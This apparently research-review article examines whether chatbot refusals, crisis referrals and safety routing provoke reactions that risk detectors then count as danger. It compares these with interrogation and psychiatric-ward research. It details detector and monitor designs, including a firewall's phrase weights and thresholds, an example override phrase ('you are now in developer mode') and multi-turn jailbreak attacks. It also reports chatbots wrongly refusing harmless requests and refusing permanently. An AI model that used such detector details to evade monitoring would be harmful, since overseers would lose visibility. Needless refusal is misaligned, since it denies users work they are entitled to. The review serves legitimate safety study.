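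The comparison of message types is weaker than the comparison of who left, because the messages after compliance came from a general sample instead of matched requests. Some of the extra trickery probably reflects who gets refused. Kireyev also looked only at the chatbot's first response, and many users of both services were enthusiasts testing what the models would do. The data cover refusals of risky requests in general, and a person writing about suicide might respond quite differently to a hotline message.

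Another analysis of the same two collections found less evidence of annoyance. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and that they were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback or in random samples. If most refusals drew complaints, refusals should have been more common before negative feedback. But a sample contains so few refusals that a moderate difference would be easy to miss. The result suggests that refusals cause only a small part of users' dissatisfaction.

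People's dislike of refusals is much clearer when they can choose an alternative. According to Kireyev, Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for other responses. The analysis did not adjust for the kind of request, and people may vote for the other answer without being upset by the refusal.

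### Can an abrupt refusal cause lasting harm?

The strongest claim about chatbot refusals is that they can cause psychological harm when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* introduced this idea in December 2025 and called it Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the protective measure rather than the original problem.

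In the proposed mechanism, a person confides in a chatbot, it responds warmly, and the person comes to feel safe with it. When they reveal something more serious, the safety rules replace the warm responses with scripted ones. The person feels rejected or ashamed, perhaps when they most need support, and becomes less willing to confide in anyone, human or machine. The argument draws on attachment theory, which describes how people react when someone they depend on withdraws, and on the ethics of psychotherapy, which regards stopping treatment without preparing the client as abandonment.

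The paper is a viewpoint with no data of its own. Its main case is an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automatic warning interrupted. Another weakness, which the paper partly concedes, is that the comparison with therapy is imperfect because a chatbot and its user have no agreed goals or professional relationship. Someone who feels attached to a chatbot might experience a refusal as abandonment, but someone who uses it like a search engine probably would not.

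Several users in Tang and colleagues' interviews described a sudden loss of warmth, which fits the early part of this account. The interviews offer less support for the claim of lasting harm. The man who lost his temper with his "friend" later decided that it had been right, and respondents rated the long-term effects of refusals slightly better than the short-term ones. Those ratings were guesses about other people's experiences, so they are weak evidence either way.

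If the hypothesis is correct for some users, a higher risk score after a refusal would be accurate for them, but not for the man with the essay.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some interventions do not depend on a detector. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, as signed in October 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also repeat this reminder every three hours and suggest taking a break.

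Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that reminding users a chatbot is not human could backfire. People who seek out a companion chatbot generally know this already, and telling an isolated person that their one source of support is not human may make them feel more alone. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, a study of role-play companions, also warn against assuming that repeated reminders help everyone. The backfire effect is still a prediction rather than a measured result.

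Timing could matter. Several people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to explain what it could and could not do before they came to rely on it. One called such information "another word for care". New York's opening notice is close to what they asked for, but a reminder three hours into an emotional conversation could feel more like the sudden change of voice they disliked.

A timed reminder could also start the loop. Suppose the man with the essay has never come near the threshold, but the three-hour notice irritates him. If a detector counts his irritated reply as a sign of risk, a message that had nothing to do with his risk will have caused the conversation's first false alarm.

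Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. From July 2027, California companies must report each year how many of these referrals they made. The total will not show whether ten referrals went to ten people or to one person, or how anyone reacted. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard messages that are easy to defend in court, including the generic referrals that some of their interviewees found dismissive.

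### When ChatGPT began switching models

The best-known dispute over a deployed safety response concerns ChatGPT's safety routing. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons before it answers, whichever model the user had selected. The switching that Turley described had begun by the end of September. In October, OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated version of its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to recognise distress better.

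Some users were angry that they had paid for one model and received another without being asked. They might have been just as angry if OpenAI had switched models to save money. Others felt that the system had treated ordinary emotion as a danger sign, and only this objection resembles the complaint of the man with the essay. The two objections are hard to separate in public posts, especially because many of the people who complained were attached to GPT-4o, an older model that they found warmer than its successors.

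The posts show that routing annoyed some people, but not what share of users it annoyed, because people who didn't notice a switch, or didn't mind it, had little reason to post. The posts also don't show whether an angry message about routing led to more routing.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, and thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times with each of three models, GPT-4o and two later ones, and had an AI system score all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

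| Model | Empathy | Noticing a crisis | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 8.41 | 9.70 |
| o4-mini | 8.80 | 8.93 | 9.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.83 | 9.20 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the newer models noticed crises more reliably and were less careful about advice. The difference in noticing crises was largest in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming. GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook the newer models' greater alertness for coldness.

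That conclusion goes further than their data, because they did not ask any users. The scoring system, which their own company makes, may not measure what people meant by warmth, and a person can feel rejected by a reply that scores 8.8 for empathy. They also tested the models separately, so the study does not cover a sudden switch between models mid-conversation. It does show that a change can upset people and still make a chatbot better at noticing danger.

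### People who were helped or unaffected

One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said he calmed down when the chatbot told him he was getting too worked up: "I realize it did it for a reason ..." In the model of the loop, a safety response that calms the user corresponds to a negative g. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre and considered himself lucky. This access to help may have made it easier for him to take the advice well.

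Deng and colleagues tracked people's moods as they chatted, which most other studies have not done. They built a platform modelled on Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, and recruited 102 adults in Australia who already used such companions. The participants chatted for a week and then stopped for a week. They rated their mood several times a day by choosing an emoji, and filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

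Participants' mood usually improved over a day's chat, but it sometimes dropped after an explicit refusal. One participant made a sexual advance to a character and got a joking rebuff, and their mood rating fell from 5 to 3 on the emoji scale. After other refusals, mood stayed the same. The researchers give examples but no count, and they think mood depended mainly on whether people got the response they wanted. The characters usually played along with violence and harassment, so the study contains fewer refusals than its volume of risky content might suggest.

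Deng and colleagues ran all 17,305 exchanges through OpenAI's moderation tool, which screens for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and two of the researchers checked what it flagged. They had divided the participants into four groups by their levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start. About 24% of the healthiest group's exchanges were flagged, compared with 6% to 12% in the other three groups. The healthiest group's depression scores barely changed over the two weeks.

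Much of the flagged material was fiction. In one exchange, a participant happily described cutting off an opponent's hands and head, and the character cheered them on. Healthy users may simply have enjoyed more violent stories. The comparison is limited because two of the more vulnerable groups had only 10 and 12 members, and the study excluded people with serious mental health conditions. In this sample, people with more flagged exchanges did not necessarily have worse mental health, and a detector that added up the flags would have scored the healthiest group highest.

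## Do detectors count the reaction, or the intervention itself, as risk?

Some detectors count the reaction as risk, and some count the intervention itself. One published scoring rule can block a person for resending a refused request, and another type of detector gives a high score to the text of the refusal. The evidence about anger is weaker and concerns general content moderation, not crisis detection. Most of the detectors below are research prototypes or open-source tools for catching people who want to misuse a chatbot. They show what a scoring rule can do, but not how the detectors behind ChatGPT or Claude work.

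### Scoring one message or the whole conversation

A message-level detector, which scores each message alone, can miss gradual misuse just as it can miss gradual signs of distress, because people can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look harmless. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give the example of someone who asks a series of narrow technical questions whose answers are each acceptable but together make up a forbidden procedure. They count a conversation as this kind of misuse if it breaks the rules as a whole, every message scores below the message-level threshold, and a score based on the history would reach its own threshold.

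Tests with automated attackers show how much a message-level detector can miss. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) defended two small open models against X-Teaming, a system in which several AI agents work together to plan jailbreaks, or attempts to make a chatbot break its safety rules. At the first message, their conversation-level defence caught only 18% of the attacks on one model and 29% on the other, and it needed at least one more message for the rest. On the first model, 4% of the attacks eventually succeeded, compared with 64% and 86% under two older defences that checked each message separately. The advantage depended on the attack, since the same older defences let through only 3% and 5% of attacks by a second method, Tempest.

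How much provoked signals affect a conversation-level detector depends on which signals it counts and whether they ever expire.

### A formula that turns repetition into a block

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives a complete scoring formula, so we can work out exactly how a person's score changes when they react to a refusal. The formula is part of an open-source firewall, a program that sits between an app and a chatbot and checks every request. The firewall has to decide within a fraction of a second and without calling another AI model, so it searches the user's messages for set phrases.

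Each phrase belongs to a category with a weight. "You are now in developer mode", for example, counts as role confusion and scores 0.5, while a claim that an administrator has given permission scores 0.3. A message that matches several categories gets the sum of their weights, up to a maximum of 1. The formula then combines the messages:

score = peak + 0.45 × share of matching messages + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

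The peak is the highest score of any single message. The category term is zero if only one category appears, or none. There are two bonuses:

- **Escalation** adds 0.2 if the scores have risen with every message over the last three or more.
- **Repetition** adds 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are very similar.

The firewall caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if it is 0.7 or more.

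Corll chose this design because an average doesn't rise when a user persists. Twenty messages that each score 0.5 have an average of 0.5, the same as one such message. Under the new formula, four messages scoring 0.5 in the same category produce 0.5 + 0.45, or 0.95, and the firewall blocks the fourth. If only the last of four messages matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is about 0.41 and the request goes through.

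Suppose the man with the essay asks a chatbot to help him edit a passage about that winter. The chatbot refuses his 25-word request three times, and each time he changes a word and sends it again, so he sends four versions in all. None of them contains a suspicious phrase, so the peak, the share of matching messages and the category term are all zero. But the four versions form three consecutive similar pairs, which trigger the repetition bonus. His score is 0.7, and the firewall blocks him.

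The formula compares every run of three consecutive words in the two messages. The messages count as similar if more than half of the distinct runs across both appear in each. A 25-word message has 23 runs, and changing one word in the middle alters three of them. The two versions then share 20 runs out of 26, or 77%. If he changes two words that are far apart, they share 59%, which still counts. With three such changes they share 44%, which doesn't. The rule excludes messages of fewer than 20 tokens (roughly, words), so he could send "please just answer" repeatedly without triggering the bonus.

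The repetition bonus is enough by itself to trigger a block, since the firewall blocks at 0.7 or more, although Corll describes it as "near-threshold alone". It also doesn't seem to fade, because the published rule limits the escalation bonus to the latest messages but sets no such limit for repetition. If the app resends the earlier messages with each new one, as chat apps normally do, the firewall would block the man's fifth message too, even if it asked for a soup recipe. In the small model of the loop, that would be a persistence of 1.

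A user can trigger this false alarm without being angry. The rule blocks a man who patiently resends a long, polite request, but may not block one who sends short insults. Repetition was also the most common reaction among people who wrote something after a refusal in Kireyev's chat logs. The share who would trigger this rule is unknown, because many of the repeated requests were probably too short or too different to count, and few people may have tried three more times.

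Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 121 of the 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). All 121 came from a set of 10,000 logged ChatGPT conversations, and Corll attributes them to harmless phrases such as "you are now in character as", not to repetition. This suggests people seldom resend a long message three times in ordinary use.

However, the 1.20% is weak evidence about people who have just met an intervention, because the firewall was not running when these conversations took place and nobody in them was reacting to one of its blocks. ChatGPT's own refusals were also rare in WildChat, the collection these conversations came from. Corll also kept only conversations whose messages were all automatically labelled non-toxic. That is a sensible way to collect harmless examples, but it leaves out harmless people who swore at the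 chatbot.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark for how well chatbots recover after refusing a harmless request, has a similar gap. Its simulated users ask again and make their good intentions clearer, which is much closer to the man's situation, but their instructions forbid them to complain about the refusal.

The repetition bonus was barely tested on attacks either. Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attack conversations from a collection of jailbreak sentences and built none of them around resending one request. Only the other nine, which were handwritten, included that tactic. The formula's good overall results are therefore almost no evidence that 0.7 is the right size for this bonus.

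### When a refusal raises the score by itself

Corll's formula scores only what comes from the user and the app's tools, so a refusal can affect the score only through the user's reaction. Other detectors also use the chatbot's replies, so a refusal can raise their scores directly.

Mishra and colleagues count a falling rate of refusals during a conversation as a warning sign. They reason that a manipulative user may wear a chatbot down until it stops refusing. The detector marks each of the last six replies as a refusal or not, fits a straight line through the marks and scores a downward slope as risk.

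But refusals also become less frequent when a chatbot corrects a mistake. Suppose it wrongly refuses the man's first two requests, he explains that he is writing about the past, and it answers the next four. The refusals fall at a rate of about 0.23 per message, which counts as risk. If the chatbot had understood him from the start, the rate would have been zero. His score is therefore higher because the chatbot made a mistake and corrected it, at least until the refusals drop out of the six-reply window.

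With the suggested weights, declining refusals can add at most 0.1 to a score whose warning threshold is 0.45. But on a set of synthetic conversations covering five kinds of misuse, the score with those weights ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When Mishra and colleagues searched for better weights, the best combination reached 78% and gave 95% of the weight to declining refusals. So the signal seems to help identify misuse, at least in synthetic conversations, and tuning the detector for accuracy would make it depend heavily on the chatbot's past refusals. A trained version of the detector also takes refusals as an input, together with the score from any existing message-level filter, so an earlier false alarm could feed directly into the new score.

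In the defence by Ma and colleagues, once the system refuses one message, it refuses every later message without evaluating it. The refusals continue even if the user doesn't react to the first one or calmly explains the request. Ma and colleagues chose this rule because attackers rephrase requests that are refused. Removing the rule raised the success rate of X-Teaming attacks on one model from 1.6% to 5.2%.

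Ma and colleagues tested for unnecessary refusals with questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The defence raised refusals of such questions by 2.8 percentage points on each model. Each conversation contained only one question, so the test could not show how permanent refusal affects a harmless person who asks another. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too strict for general use, and suggest that a system could allow recovery.

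A chatbot may also use its own earlier refusals as a guide to whether it should answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) placed an unrelated refusal earlier in the chat, and five of nine models became less likely to answer the next request, while two became more likely. However, the models also became less likely to answer after a harmless question that they had answered.

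### Matched transcripts that end in a refusal

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides the most direct test of how detectors score a refusal. Its detectors, called monitors, follow an AI agent's work and give each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10. In the transcripts, a user splits a harmful task, such as stealing passwords by email, into small requests that look innocent, and the agent carries them out.

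Pramod and colleagues then made a second version of 548 of these transcripts. Each copy is identical to the original until just before the agent's first harmful action, when the agent instead refuses in one to three sentences that name the concern, for instance that the requests appear to enable fraud. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, then checked how many of the copies it flagged.

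The result depended on what they had asked the monitor to judge.

| What the monitor judges | Copies flagged, on most models | Score for the refusal message |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest action | 28–48% | About 1 |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 82–99% | 8.0–9.3 |

The 28–48% is well above the 10% allowance, but nearly all of those flags fell on the agent's preparations, before it refused. These monitors usually gave the refusal itself the lowest possible score, but they could not withdraw the earlier flags.

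The monitors that judged intent did react to the refusal, scoring it between 8.0 and 9.3 on every model except the smallest, which scored it 6.9. Pramod and colleagues suggest that when a message declines because the requests look like fraud, a monitor looking for malicious intent will treat this as confirmation. However, the refusal was rarely the first thing a monitor flagged. On the model they examined most closely, the monitor had already flagged 88% of the copies before the refusal, and it flagged the refusal first in another 8%.

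This is good evidence that a monitor can score an intervention's own text as risk, but not that it would do so for the man with the essay. An AI model wrote the transcripts, and the requests in them were harmful, so a high score was right about the user even though the agent had declined. The copies also end with the refusal, so they contain no user reply to score. Researchers could easily run the same test with harmless requests and mistaken refusals. A mistaken refusal can contain the same accusing words as a correct one, and Li and colleagues found that such words are common. A hotline message might also raise the score if the system adds it to the text that the detector scores, because the message mentions suicide.

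### Anger at the chatbot

The man's irritated reply to the hotline message is a different kind of signal, and the best evidence on it comes from a general moderation tool. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023. The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the collections that Kireyev used. OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled each message without seeing the rest of the conversation.

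Zeng and colleagues wrote a second detector, a list of word patterns for hostility towards the chatbot. The patterns cover insults and threats, but also jailbreak attempts and aggressive demands. The list matched 31,755 user messages, of which the moderation tool had labelled only 10.2% as harassment or hate.

The word patterns are crude, so this result does not show that the tool misses 90% of anger. An AI model that checked samples of the matches classed only about 40% as real cases, and only 12% for swearing. Many of the real cases were jailbreak attempts, which can be polite. But the result suggests that the tool responds to something other than hostility towards a chatbot. In a sample of messages that the tool labelled as harassment or hate but the word patterns did not match, only 8% were aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others asked the chatbot to produce something offensive, such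 as a racist joke.

The study also measured moderation labels after refusals, which is close to the link in question. The odds that the tool would label the user's next message as harassment or hate were 1.84 times as high after a refusal as after other replies. Some users had already been abusive before the refusal, and after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for whether the user's previous message had such a label, the odds were 1.60 times as high.

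A refusal may therefore lead to behaviour that a real detector scores as harmful. However, the refused users may have been asking for different things, since this study did not match similar requests as Kireyev's did. The tool also mostly labels requests for offensive content, so part of the increase may come from users who calmly repeated a request, such as one for a racist joke.

Apologies had a similar association. The odds of a harassment or hate label were 2.19 times as high after the chatbot apologised, or 1.64 times after the same adjustment. This is probably because a chatbot often apologises when it has failed to help, and people are annoyed by the failure rather than the apology. The same could be true of some refusals.

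These results do not show how a classifier for suicide risk would score an angry reply. The moderation tool has separate categories for harassment and self-harm, so it could label a message as hostile without flagging its writer as in danger. A crisis detector built around warning signs such as rage and agitation might not separate hostility from danger. The man's words, that he is sick of people treating him like a patient, are also much milder than most harassment.

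Frustration with ChatGPT often looks ordinary. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes frustrated messages as full of capital letters, repetition and increasingly strong denials, and gives examples such as "thats still wrong". A conversation-level detector could count any of these features as risk, but most of the examples are too short for Corll's repetition rule. Such messages were among the strongest signs that a user would stop engaging, which would end the loop.

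A chatbot can also respond to anger without any separate detector. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exposed AI assistants to repeated verbal abuse during a harmless task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped cooperating in 24 of 48 conversations with escalating abuse, and stated no way to resume. Four other setups never did this. An assistant that stops working with an abusive user has not necessarily judged that the person is dangerous. But if an earlier refusal caused the abuse, the person now faces a second, harsher intervention over a harmless task.

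### How much do repetition and anger reveal?

Designers have some reason to count repetition and hostility as risk. Corll cites research finding that jailbreaks over many messages work about as well as repeatedly trying a single attack, so designers should expect attackers to persist. Ma and colleagues' attackers also did better when they could continue after a refusal. A detector that ignored everything after an intervention would miss many such attempts, including the tricks and pressure that Kireyev found in messages after refusals.

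An intervention can change how strongly the same behaviour indicates risk. That strength depends on how much more common the behaviour is among people who pose a risk than among people who don't. Suppose that, when nothing has gone wrong, 30% of attackers repeat a long request but only 1% of harmless users do, making repetition 30 times as common among attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a repeated request raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to about 3%.

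Now suppose the chatbot has just refused, and 60% of attackers and 40% of harmless users ask again. Attackers repeat themselves more than before, but they are only 1.5 times as likely to do so as harmless users. Asking again therefore raises the chance that a user is an attacker from 0.1% to only 0.15%. A detector that gives repetition the same weight in both situations will overestimate the risk twentyfold after a refusal.

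The percentages in this example are invented, and existing data can't replace them. Kireyev's figure for repeated requests combines attackers and harmless users. Corll's test measures how often the whole formula blocks harmless people in ordinary chats, not how often they repeat themselves after a refusal. For conversations about suicide, researchers would have to compare how often people in danger and people who are safe become angry after receiving the same hotline message.

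The timing of hostility is a partial clue to its cause. In Zeng and colleagues' data, jailbreak attempts and aggressive demands were most common in a user's first message, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages, so the increase can't be due to hostile people having longer conversations. Zeng and colleagues interpret the early peak as planned misuse and the later rise as growing frustration. Their word patterns are too crude to sort individual users this way. But if their interpretation of the trend is right, an insult in the twelfth message is much weaker evidence of a plan than a jailbreak attempt in the first, and a score that only counts hostile messages gives both the same weight.

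## Has the whole loop been shown when the detector is a person?

Experiments have shown nearly the whole loop when the detector is a person. Psychologists have given people a false expectation about a stranger, then recorded how they treated the stranger, how the stranger reacted and how others judged that reaction. Together these experiments cover every step of the loop, but the two main ones did not measure the same observer's suspicion both before and after the reaction, so they can't show that suspicion rose.

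In behavioural confirmation, treating people according to an expectation draws out the expected behaviour. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Kelly. A man believes that his neighbour is hostile and tests this by throwing rocks at the neighbour's dog. The neighbour responds angrily, and the man concludes that he was right. The man's belief corresponds to a detector's first score, the rocks to an intervention, and the neighbour's anger to a provoked signal.

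An expectation can also seem to come true when nobody's behaviour has changed. Darley and Gross (1983) distinguish behavioural confirmation from a second process, in which people test their beliefs in a biased way. Someone who is sure the man with the essay is in danger might read even a calm reply as agitated. An experiment on the loop therefore has to check whether the behaviour itself changed.

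### A game with a noise weapon

Snyder and Swann recruited 108 male students at the University of Minnesota and put them in groups of three strangers. One man in each group, the target, played a game against each of the other two in turn. Before the first game, his opponent read a questionnaire that the experimenters had filled in and presented as the target's. Half of the opponents read about a man who loved contact sports and called himself cruel, aggressive and competitive. The other half read about a kind, passive man who enjoyed poetry and sailing.

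The two players sat in separate rooms and competed to react faster to a signal. They took turns with a "noise weapon", which played a tone into the other man's headphones at a level from 1 to 6. Level 1 was inoffensive, and level 6 was very irritating but not painful. The opponent had the weapon first.

Of the opponents who expected a hostile man, 61% chose loud settings on average, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. Each group had about 18 men, so the difference is six people. The targets responded in kind, with those labelled hostile setting the noise to about 4.0 on average and those labelled gentle to about 3.1. The labels were assigned at random, so the targets' own characters are unlikely to explain the difference.

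After the game, the first opponents rated the supposedly hostile targets as more aggressive, but they may have been repeating what they had read in the questionnaire. The second opponents are better judges because they had read nothing about the targets and knew nothing about the first game.

Whether the hostility lasted into the second game depended on how the target explained it to himself. Before and after the first game, the experimenters told half of the targets that people's noise settings reflect what kind of person they are, and the other half that the settings reflect how the opponent behaves.

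| Average noise level set by the target | Hostile label | Gentle label |
|---|---|---|
| First game, all targets | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Second game, if led to credit his own character | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Second game, if led to credit his opponent | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Only the men who had been encouraged to see their use of the noise as part of their character carried it over to a new opponent. The target had the weapon first this time, and those labelled hostile differed from the others from the first turn, before the new opponent could have provoked them. Among these targets, the new opponents rated the ones with the hostile label as clearly more aggressive, although they had never seen the label. The first opponent's false belief had produced behaviour that a stranger took for the target's own personality.

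Snyder and Swann overstated their result when they wrote that these targets "had become truly hostile persons". The targets played the same game both times, in a single session, and each of the four combinations of label and explanation had only about nine targets. Snyder and Swann also did not check whether the targets believed what they were told about the causes of their behaviour.

If the result does apply outside the game, it suggests that a provoked signal might outlast a conversation when the person believes what the intervention implies about him. The man with the essay blames the hotline message for his anger, so he should be calm again the next time he opens the chatbot, but someone who took the same message as proof that he was unstable might not be.

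### Interrogators who presume guilt

Police interrogation is closer to a detection system, because a judgement about the person decides what happens to them next. Under the Reid technique, a method widely taught in the United States, an officer first holds a neutral interview to judge whether the suspect is lying. Suspects who seem deceptive then face a confrontational interrogation. Kassin and Gudjonsson report in *Psychology of Confessions* that a conference audience member asked the president of the company that teaches the method whether it could make innocent people confess, and he replied, "No, because we don't interrogate innocent people."

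The research that Kassin and Gudjonsson review gives little support for such confidence. Professionals who judge whether people are lying are right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two studies used the same recorded interviews to compare untrained students, students briefly trained in the Reid technique, and police investigators.

| Judges | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 10 |
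|---|---|---|
| Untrained students | 56% | 5.91 |
| Trained students | 46% | 6.55 |
| Police investigators | 50% | 7.05 |

Some of the signs that officers look for are reactions to being questioned. David Simon, who spent a year with homicide detectives in Baltimore, listed "nervousness, fear, confusion, hostility" among what they take as signs of lying, and pointed out that people under great stress show them too. In Florida, a man named Tom Sawyer became the main suspect in a murder because he flushed and looked embarrassed during his first interview. He had a social anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat when he felt judged. Detectives interrogated him for 16 hours, and he confessed. A judge later threw out the confession, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

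Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, tested the process with 104 psychology students, paired as suspect and interrogator. Half of the suspects stole $100 in a staged theft, and the other half did something related but innocent. The researchers told half of the interrogators that most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent. Each interrogator then questioned the suspect over headphones from another room. Each of the four combinations contained 13 pairs.

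Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pushed harder for a confession. Kassin and Gudjonsson report that these interrogators also made 23% more judgements of guilt afterwards.

Next, 78 other students, who did not know what the interrogators had been told, each listened to recordings of one interrogation of each kind. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect and some both. They found suspects more defensive when the interrogator had expected guilt and, according to the abstract of *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003), "somewhat more guilty". Part of the difference in perceived guilt may come from listeners who heard the questions and picked up the interrogator's suspicion directly. The defensiveness is closer to a provoked signal, because it describes how the suspects themselves came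 across.

Interrogators pressed hardest when they expected guilt and the suspect was innocent, although listeners found innocent people's denials more plausible than guilty people's. Kassin and Gudjonsson's explanation is that these interrogators took a denial as a guilty person's resistance and tried harder. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured the pressure and not the reasons for it. If it is right, the interrogators treated good evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt. A detector would make the same mistake if it scored "I'm fine, I've already said so" as agitation and gave no weight to what the man was saying.

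Innocent people may also give an interrogator more material. In Kassin and Norwick's experiment with 72 people, 81% of the innocent suspects gave up their right to silence, compared with 36% of the guilty. Most of the innocent ones explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. The man with the essay might likewise keep explaining himself to the chatbot, where someone with a real secret might end the chat.

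An interrogator can provoke suspicious behaviour without making an accusation. Kassin and Gudjonsson describe research by Akehurst and Vrij in which interviewees moved about more when the police officer did, and people tend to read fidgeting as a sign of guilt. In an experiment by Snyder and Swann, interviewers who expected an extravert asked questions such as "How do you liven up a party?", and the answers made neutral observers think the person was extraverted. A chatbot that responds to a memory of suicidal thoughts with a series of questions about suicide could fill the conversation with the words its detector flags.

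### Did the interrogation result hold up?

Later experiments have reproduced parts of the loop. In one, eight trained interrogators accused 210 students of sharing answers when they were supposed to work alone. An expectation of guilt made the interrogators use more pressure tactics on innocent students but not on guilty ones. It also made them more likely to believe, after the interrogation, that an innocent student had cheated. The effect on false confessions fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

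In another experiment, questions that presumed guilt did not change how many people confessed. But listeners rated the people who had answered such questions as more likely to be guilty, especially if they were innocent. The interrogator's approach therefore seems to affect how suspects come across more reliably than it affects whether they confess.

In a student thesis, interviewers in a role play rated the suspect's guilt both before and after the interview, a measurement that the two main experiments lack. Those whom the researcher had encouraged to expect guilt started with somewhat higher ratings, but the two groups no longer differed reliably after the innocent suspect had explained the evidence. This is weak evidence against the loop because the attempt to create an expectation had barely worked, though it is a reminder that a conversation can correct a false belief.

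Expectations can even produce the opposite of the expected behaviour. Tong and Walther (2015) describe behavioural disconfirmation, in which people who expect an unpleasant partner compensate by being especially friendly, and the partner is friendly in return. In the model of the loop, the first person's friendliness would be an intervention with a negative g.

### Anger on psychiatric wards

Outside the laboratory, people labelled as dangerous or disturbed may have good reason to be angry about it. Snyder and Swann cite the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that prejudice can make former psychiatric patients react angrily, and that other people then take the anger as a symptom. On a psychiatric ward, staff can count such a reaction towards a formal score.

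Nurses who use the Brøset Violence Checklist record whether a patient is confused, irritable, boisterous, verbally threatening, physically threatening or attacking objects. Each behaviour present adds one point, and a higher total indicates a higher risk of violence in the near future. None of the items covers what caused the behaviour. If a nurse tells a patient that he can't go outside and he shouts at her, he might gain two points, for being irritable and boisterous, because of something she did.

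Those two points might be justified, because a patient who is furious about a refusal may really be more likely to hit someone in the next hour. His shouting would then be a provoked signal of new harm, and the checklist could predict violence accurately while the staff kept provoking it.

Research on psychiatric wards suggests that staff behaviour affects patients' risky behaviour. *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015) uses "conflict" for patients' risky behaviour, such as aggression, self-harm or trying to leave, and "containment" for staff responses such as restraint, seclusion or forced medication. Rates of both vary widely between wards, and differences between patients do not fully explain the variation. Bowers's group built a model called Safewards from a review of 1,177 papers. It focuses on flashpoints, which *Safewards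 Impact in Inpatient Mental Health Units in Victoria, Australia* defines as situations that signal and precede conflict. Flashpoints can arise from a ward's rules and staff as well as its patients, and how staff handle them can make conflict more or less likely.

Bowers and colleagues tested the model in a randomised trial on 31 wards at 15 hospitals in and around London. Sixteen wards adopted ten changes. For example, staff put up short tips on handling flashpoints, said something good about each patient when handing over to the next shift, and looked out for bad news that a patient might need to talk through. After a frightening incident, they explained to everyone what had happened. Staff on the other 15 wards got a programme to improve their physical health. The researchers told both groups of staff to expect less conflict.

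At the end of each shift, the nurse in charge counted 22 kinds of conflict and 8 kinds of containment. On shifts with any conflict, the Safewards wards had 15% fewer incidents than the comparison wards (95% interval: 5.7% to 23.7%). On shifts with any containment, the Safewards wards used containment 23.2% less (9.9% to 35.5%), according to a correction by Bowers, James and colleagues (2016). The number of shifts with no incidents did not clearly change.

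Several things weaken this result:

- More than half of the shift reports from the final phase were missing. Bowers and colleagues calculated that the effect on conflict would disappear if the missing Safewards shifts had about two more incidents each than the recorded ones.
- Researchers who visited the wards saw evidence of only 38% of what the staff were supposed to be doing. This would normally make the effect look smaller than it could be.
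- The nurses who were trying to treat patients differently also counted the incidents. They may have become slower to call something verbal aggression.

The trial supports the middle of the loop, since patients' recorded behaviour improved when staff changed theirs. It did not measure risk scores. It also tested ten changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from gentler refusals or restrictions.

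### From people to software

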